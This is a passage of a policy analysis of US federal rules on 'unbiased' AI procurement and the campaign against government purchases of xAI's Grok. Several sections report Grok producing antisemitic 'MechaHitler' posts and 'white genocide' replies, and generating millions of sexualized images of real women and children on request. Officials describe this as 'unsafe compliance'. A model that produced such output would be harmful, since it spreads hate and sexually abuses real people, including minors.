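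Larger companies made the same complaint about responsibility. Palantir, which sells data platforms that run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for those models and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. According to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wrote that contractors in such roles cannot "guarantee model neutrality". This is a good objection to making resellers vouch for a model, but a much weaker one when applied to a company like xAI, which trains its own model and writes its own prompts.

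The objection about testing applies to every vendor. All three versions let the government run automated tests on a vendor's model. Under the June draft, it could keep the questions and methods secret until it cited the results against a vendor. ACT accepts that publishing the exact questions would encourage companies to train their models to pass them, so it asks for a general description of the tests, fixed when the parties sign. It worries that an official who is unhappy with a company could otherwise change the method, and it cites the Anthropic dispute as a reason to take this risk seriously. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wants the government to use widely available tests. Its *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) also asks GSA to limit the duty to "commercially reasonable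 efforts", which is much like the wording GSA had just removed.

In published tests of chatbots, the results depend heavily on the method. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, ranked first of four models for balance in The Washington Post's test and last in Vetto's. An official who can choose the test afterward can nearly choose the result. Neutrality may still be measurable, but a contract would have to define it and specify how to measure it, and GSA's drafts did neither.

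### What GSA kept

GSA largely gave up on writing neutrality into the clause. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the final text, released at the end of September, drops the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. This passage omits the order's word "truthful", so it seems to require an honest attempt at accuracy rather than a correct answer every time. Vendors could hardly have promised more, because chatbots often get facts about elections wrong.

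The vendor with the slanted minimum wage prompt would now be in a much better position, whether or not it published the prompt, because the clause no longer specifically prohibits such a line. An agency could still argue that a vendor who writes one is not making reasonable efforts at objectivity.

The government still kept most of its power to act. It can test a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors" that it chooses, and it can suspend the model at any time without first finding a performance problem. On request, contractors must also provide documents on their compliance with the "unbiased AI principles," even though GSA cut the list of principles from the clause.

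Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to the principles with "Hallelujah". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), she said the changes reflect how "unworkable" the requirement is "both technically and contractually", but acknowledged that GSA could only change so much while the order stands. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology expects the shorter version to have "significantly fewer harmful effects", but he thinks an official could still use the duty of objectivity to "force the hand of a vendor".

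Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was more worried about the testing language. She supports checking models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and fears that officials could apply the label to whatever they dislike. Her concern seems justified. The label clearly fits a model that brings up "white genocide" when someone asks about baseball, but an official could also apply it to a model that mentions discrimination in a summary of housing policy. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw "many improvements" but thought that parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the federal market.

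Two of the remaining obligations look weaker when applied to Grok. One requires a contractor to tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that materially increases a model's bias or makes it less truthful. The faulty update behind Grok's Hitler posts was live on X for 16 hours. If the same thing happened to a government model, xAI could remove the code the next day and still have most of a week to report it.

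The other is the cap on decommissioning costs, which are the costs of taking a model out of government use after the vendor breaches its contract. The cap is 25% of the affected task or delivery order, which could be a serious sum on a large order. But Hickok reports that xAI agreed to supply Grok for 42 cents per agency. If an agency's order were worth only 42 cents, the cap would be about 10 cents, which would not deter xAI, although losing the government as a customer might still matter a great deal.

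The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, as a class deviation, a departure from GSA's regulations that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers can choose to add it to existing contracts. GSA also planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large set of standing contracts through which agencies buy commercial products, in an update scheduled for November 6, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. It is unclear whether GSA met that date. GSA had already postponed this step at least once, after the objections to the March draft.

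### How two departments apply the memo

The order still requires agencies to write both principles into their LLM contracts. Since GSA's clause no longer contains the neutrality principle, an agency that uses the clause may have to add its own terms.

The Department of Energy had already written contract terms in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to contracting officers dated May 8. The letter has the same title as the OMB memo but is much more demanding. Its clause requires that a model's default behavior show no systematic lean for or against any party, ideology or viewpoint, whether or not anyone intended the lean. GPT-4's Democratic lean on political questionnaires would not violate the order unless OpenAI had intended it, but a similar lean could put a vendor in breach of the Energy Department's clause.

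The letter repeats the order's disclosure exception in its definitions, but the clause itself excuses only a user's explicit request for a particular perspective. The published minimum wage prompt would probably fail under this clause too.

The department also comes closer than GSA to specifying a test. Contractors must run and document bias evaluations on government-approved test sets. Where feasible, the test sets include pairs of opposing prompts, like those in Anthropic's test of Grok and other models. They must also verify compliance again every year and describe their system prompts if the department asks. If a contractor doesn't fix a problem within a set period, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract.

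A vendor would therefore have a better idea of how the Energy Department will judge its model than it would under the GSA clause. This answers part of the industry's objection, but the department still doesn't define how large a slant must be to count as "systematic". It also exempts national security systems, though it encourages compliance there. For now, it leaves out its management and operating contracts, the kind under which outside organizations run the national laboratories, citing in its letter the difficulty of applying the policy to research.

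The Pentagon took longer to issue guidance and left more decisions to its buyers. John Tenaglia, who heads its contracting policy office, sent guidance to acquisition leaders on October 20, 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline for updated policies. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates. The office requesting the model uses the first to select which transparency requirements will apply. The second lists the documents vendors must submit, and the third provides language for the contract.

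Tenaglia's memo makes compliance mandatory but lets each part of the department adapt the wording to the context and risk of its purchase, so two commands could buy the same model on different terms. One could do so after reading the model's system prompt, and the other after seeing only a usage policy, a model card and a tutorial.

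## What happened when critics asked the government to apply the order to Grok?

The government kept buying Grok. A coalition of advocacy groups wrote to OMB three times between August 2025 and February 2026 asking it to stop, but OMB does not appear to have replied publicly. The fullest official response came from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, when senators questioned him. He made a concession, but a smaller one than the coalition later claimed.

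### The Pentagon contract and the first letter

xAI announced on July 14, 2025, that it had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. This was six days after Grok's Hitler posts and nine days before Trump signed the order. According to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025), the Pentagon's AI office announced awards to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the same day, and xAI said that every federal agency could now buy its products.

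xAI was the least obvious choice of the four. Under President Biden, the same Pentagon office had declined to pursue Grok, partly because of its weak safety guardrails, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026). In a later letter to the Pentagon, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, cited an NBC News report that xAI was a late addition and lacked the "reputation or track record" that usually wins such contracts (Warren (2026) also asked what testing the department had done).

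Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, organized the first letter to OMB Director Vought. More than 30 groups signed it on August 28. Public Citizen (2025) cited Grok's "white genocide" replies, its doubts about the Holocaust death toll, "MechaHitler", climate denial and sexual images made without consent. The groups argued that Grok was neither truthful nor neutral and that the order therefore ruled it out.

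The groups' examples came from the public version of Grok, and a list of bad outputs can't establish the intent needed to show a violation of the neutrality principle. The groups wrote that the incidents "demonstrate a clear ideological judgment" but didn't try to show whose judgment it was. They had a better case under the truth-seeking principle, where intent doesn't matter. The timing was awkward, though, because OMB had not yet written its guidance.

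The groups also relied on an earlier rule, M-25-21, which is OMB's April 2025 memo on how agencies use AI. According to the letters, it requires agencies to stop using an AI system if they cannot properly mitigate its risks, and a companion memo, M-25-22, applies the same standard to AI that agencies buy. The groups argued that agencies had no basis for thinking Grok's risks were under control, because Grok had failed repeatedly and xAI had released no safety tests. They also complained that no agency had published the evaluation of Grok that, on their reading, the two memos require.

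This argument avoids the problem of intent, but an agency could still dispute that it applies to its own use of Grok. J.B. Branch, who works on AI accountability at Public Citizen, describes the memos as requiring risk-based review for "high-impact" AI (Branch (2026), in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*). An agency that uses Grok only to draft emails could reply that this use isn't high-impact. It could also argue that the risks of a bot posting on X don't apply to a tool for its own staff. The coalition needed evidence about particular federal uses to answer either point, and the August letter contains none.

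In the letter, Public Citizen also argued that no LLM should be trusted for federal use until Congress passes robust legislation. A clean test result for Grok would therefore probably not have satisfied the group, though that doesn't make its criticism of Grok wrong.

### What Kratsios conceded

Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 10, 2025. The official transcript is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). Public Citizen later quoted his exchanges with four senators.

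Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, complained about left-leaning answers from ChatGPT. Kratsios replied that the order had "pretty harsh" consequences for selling the government an untruthful model. This exchange wasn't about Grok.

Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, asked why the administration was using Grok despite its racist and antisemitic output. Kratsios said the administration took accuracy seriously "no matter what type of bias" a model had. Peters asked whether antisemitic content was acceptable because it wasn't woke. Kratsios got as far as "any type of bias in models is" before Peters cut him off.

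Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, asked him to commit to keeping agencies from using AI that promotes antisemitic conspiracy theories. He committed only to carrying out the order. When she pressed him, he said her examples "obviously aren't truth-seeking and accurate", according to her office's *During Rosen Questioning, Trump Administration Refuses to Directly Commit*, and that the order was meant to help avoid such behavior.

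Edward Markey pressed Kratsios furthest. He first asked about a hypothetical model whose output stated that its developer had intentionally trained it to adopt a political viewpoint. Kratsios said such a model would violate the order if it wasn't truthful or accurate. Markey then read out a Grok post stating that xAI had tried to train it "to appeal to the right". He asked whether this was a violation, whether it counted as ideological bias, and whether xAI should lose its eligibility for federal contracts. Kratsios answered "Yes", but added that the restrictions would apply to models that fell short of the standard "as defined by the guidance that has yet to be promulgated".

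Kratsios conceded that the antisemitic outputs Rosen described were untruthful and were the kind of behavior the order targets. He also answered yes to a three-part question, but made the consequence depend on standards that OMB hadn't written. He did not say that the version of Grok that agencies were buying violated the order. That decision was not his, because the order leaves the guidance to OMB and the purchasing to agencies.

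Kratsios also kept answering Markey's questions about neutrality as if they were about accuracy, but a model can be slanted without stating anything false. He never explained how the neutrality principle would apply to Grok.

The coalition made the testimony sound more definite than it was. Its second letter, Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), called the remarks an official acknowledgment that Grok's outputs violate the order. It listed Holocaust denial among the behaviors he had been asked about, though the Holocaust doesn't come up in any of the four exchanges. It also placed his conditional answer to Markey after the senator presented the Grok post, but in the transcript the answer came before. The letter left out the later "Yes", even though that answer supported the coalition's case better than anything else in the hearing.

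### The 42-cent agreement

Fifteen days after the hearing, GSA announced a OneGov agreement for Grok, a government-wide deal that lets any agency buy a product on set terms. According to GSA (2025), each agency could get Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents. The offer would last until March 2027, the longest term of any OneGov AI agreement at that point, and xAI promised to provide engineers to help agencies use the models.

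GSA had nearly reached a deal for Grok earlier in the year. FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* cites a Wired report that the plan fell through after the Hitler posts. At the hearing, Rosen cited a later Wired report that the White House had pressured GSA to approve Grok. According to FedScoop, GSA defended its review process as a "careful balance of speed and rigor".

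An unnamed GSA official described that review to FedScoop. The agency's AI safety team tested Grok 3 and Grok 4, tried to reproduce the reported problems and find their cause, and looked for systematic bias. The team passed the results to the office of GSA's chief data officer, which decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines.

GSA's review is the closest any agency is known to have come to judging Grok under the order, but outsiders can't tell how good it was because GSA does not appear to have published the questions, the results or the guidelines. GSA also used its own guidelines, since OMB did not explain how to apply the order until 11 weeks later. The decision may have been reasonable, since Grok's business version was much more neutral in the New York Times test.

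In its second letter, sent on October 29, the coalition asked OMB to suspend Grok until a compliance review was complete and to require publication of any safety tests and risk assessments. It also asked for an explanation of how the contract fit the administration's rules. At a minimum, it wanted OMB to say whether anyone had evaluated Grok under the order.

FedScoop's *Advocacy groups escalate fight over Grok in government after OneGov deal* reports that OMB and GSA did not respond to questions about the letter, and that xAI sent the reporter an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies". Edward Forst, then the nominee to run GSA, had told senators the week before that he wasn't involved in the deal but was open to looking into how it came about. It is unclear whether he looked into it.

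### The sexualized images and the third letter

In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to undress women and girls in photographs, and Grok often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images within days. Warren's letter cites an estimate of more than 23,000 sexualized images of children.

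Musk announced in January that xAI would limit the image tools to paying customers. Branch writes that harmful images continued after the first restrictions, and that broader ones came only after regulators in the European Union and Britain opened investigations and two Asian countries temporarily banned Grok. French authorities searched X's Paris offices on February 3.

The coalition had sent its third letter the day before. The letter, Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), argued that the images alone required agencies to suspend Grok under M-25-21, because xAI had failed to control a foreseeable risk of severe harm. It repeated the coalition's earlier requests and also demanded a formal investigation into how Grok had been approved.

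The images are poor evidence of a breach of the order. A doctored photograph is neither a false answer to a factual question nor a partisan judgment, and the order may not cover image generation. The images support a much stronger case under M-25-21, which the coalition reads as covering severe risks of any kind, but the coalition did not show that the version of Grok sold to agencies could make such images.

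By February the groups could have made a stronger argument under the executive order. OMB's guidance had applied to new purchase orders since December, so an agency that ordered Grok in January should have collected the required documents and written the two principles into its contract, even though GSA's agreement with xAI was older. In their third letter, the groups didn't cite that guidance or ask whether any agency had followed it.

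Branch's February article came closer to what the coalition needed because it described an actual federal use. The Energy Department was piloting Grok at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons, to answer questions, summarize material and draft documents. The department's inventory listed pre-deployment testing and the AI impact assessment as "in-progress". This suggests staff were using Grok before the checks were complete, although the department may have meant to carry out some of them through the pilot.

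No agency appears to have published an assessment of Grok under the order's two principles, before or after the third letter.

### The case for buying Grok

GSA and the Pentagon have defended buying Grok mainly for reasons that have little to do with the order. When the OneGov deal was announced, Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, said wide access to advanced models was "essential" to efficient government. GSA was also offering products from Grok's main competitors, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency considered all AI companies "equally". At the Senate hearing, Schmitt argued for having as many developers in the market as possible, and Kratsios agreed. An agency could add Grok to the other models it was trying for 42 cents.

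In his statement for the announcement, Musk praised xAI's computing power and the capability of its models but did not mention truth-seeking, his usual selling point.

The Pentagon had a more specific reason, since it wanted an alternative to Claude on classified networks. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose, while xAI accepted that condition, according to The Wall Street Journal. Google and OpenAI were not alternatives in February 2026 because they had approval only for unclassified work. Officials had also found Grok good at imitating an adversary in war games. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called xAI one of America's "national champion" AI companies.

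Others in government disagreed. A GSA team circulated an internal report to senior officials on Grok's safety failures. The report said these reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok did too much of what users told it when it ran without added protections. Largely because of safety concerns, GSA kept Grok off USAi, its platform where federal employees can try different models. Gruenbaum replied that GSA had followed its procedures and stood by its decision to keep Grok "on schedule", which probably refers to GSA's set of standing contracts.

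At the Pentagon, the team of Matthew Johnson, the chief of responsible AI, sent memos up the chain of command questioning whether Grok met government ethics standards. Johnson left in February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. The National Security Agency had found in a classified November 2024 review that Grok raised security concerns that other models, including Claude, did not. Gregory Allen, who formerly worked on the Pentagon's AI strategy, said he did not consider Grok and Claude equal in performance.

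Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* treated these warnings as support for the group's campaign. They do support its argument about risk, but they are much weaker evidence that Grok violates the order. The reported concerns were about security, manipulation and excessive obedience, and none of the officials is reported to have said that Grok failed the truth-seeking or neutrality principle. GSA could also point to the phrase "unguarded configurations" and argue that agencies would use a better protected version.

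### The removal of Anthropic

No vendor appears to have lost a contract or paid a penalty under the order. The government did act against the AI company Anthropic in 2026, but it gave different reasons.

In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would add Grok and criticized AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars". Fortune (2026) reports that he was referring to Anthropic and its limits on military use of Claude. After Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, GSA announced on February 27 that it was removing the company from USAi and from its standing contracts. That same day, the Journal published its account of the warnings about Grok.

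GSA cited the president's directive and did not mention the order. The Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk were based on two procurement and security statutes, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). None of these grounds concerned false or slanted answers from Claude, so the order seems to have played no formal part.

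A federal judge paused the directive on March 26, and GSA restored Anthropic's products. On August 27, the same judge ruled for the company and threw out one of the two designations. A separate case over the other is in the appeals court in Washington. On September 2, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government and Anthropic were "in tune together". A day later, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, posted that the company was still a designated supply chain risk.

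Critics of the Grok purchases can fairly point out that the government removed Anthropic's models without the notice and time to fix problems that a vendor would normally get under the order. The government clearly could have suspended Grok during a review. But the court found that removing Anthropic's models was unlawful retaliation, so that removal is a poor model for suspending Grok. An agency that dropped Grok would have a stronger legal position if it relied on documented failures in the product rather than on Musk's politics.

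### Grok's position in late 2026

Grok is still for sale to every federal agency. GSA's *Buy SI* page, last updated on November 25, 2026, lists it at 42 cents per agency until March 2027 and directs buyers to a reseller. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's name for AI.) Anthropic is on the same list, in a better position than before the dispute. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) describes its new agreement, which gives agencies 40% off usage with no minimum purchase. According to the GSA page, that discount lasts until January 2029 and covers state and local governments, while the Grok offer is for federal agencies only.

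Grok hasn't become popular despite its 42-cent price. Reuters reviewed more than 400 documented federal uses of AI in 2025 and found Grok in only three, according to The American Bazaar. Agencies mostly used it for routine work, such as drafting documents. The count is weak evidence of how much they used it in 2026, when Grok got its biggest opportunity so far.

That opportunity was GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, which serves about three million military and civilian personnel. In December 2025, the Pentagon announced that Grok would join the platform as soon as early 2026 (Chu, 2025). It added Grok and a version of ChatGPT on August 31 for sensitive but unclassified work (NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*). The platform already had Google's Gemini but did not include Claude.

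Musk merged xAI with SpaceX earlier in 2026, and the Pentagon's version of Grok comes from SpaceX under the name Starshield AI. DefenseScoop reports that it includes adjustable reasoning modes and reusable "playbooks" for storing an office's know-how. GSA's page still lists xAI as the vendor.

Grok's role on classified networks is harder to establish. Warren's March letter cites an Axios report that xAI and the Pentagon had agreed in February on classified use. She set a March 30 deadline for receiving a copy of the agreement and details of any testing, but it is unclear whether she received them.

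GenAI.mil handles everyday unclassified work, so much of its use probably falls outside the exemption for national security systems, and OMB's guidance on the order would apply to that use. The Pentagon issued its own instructions for following the guidance on October 20, seven weeks after giving its personnel access to Grok.
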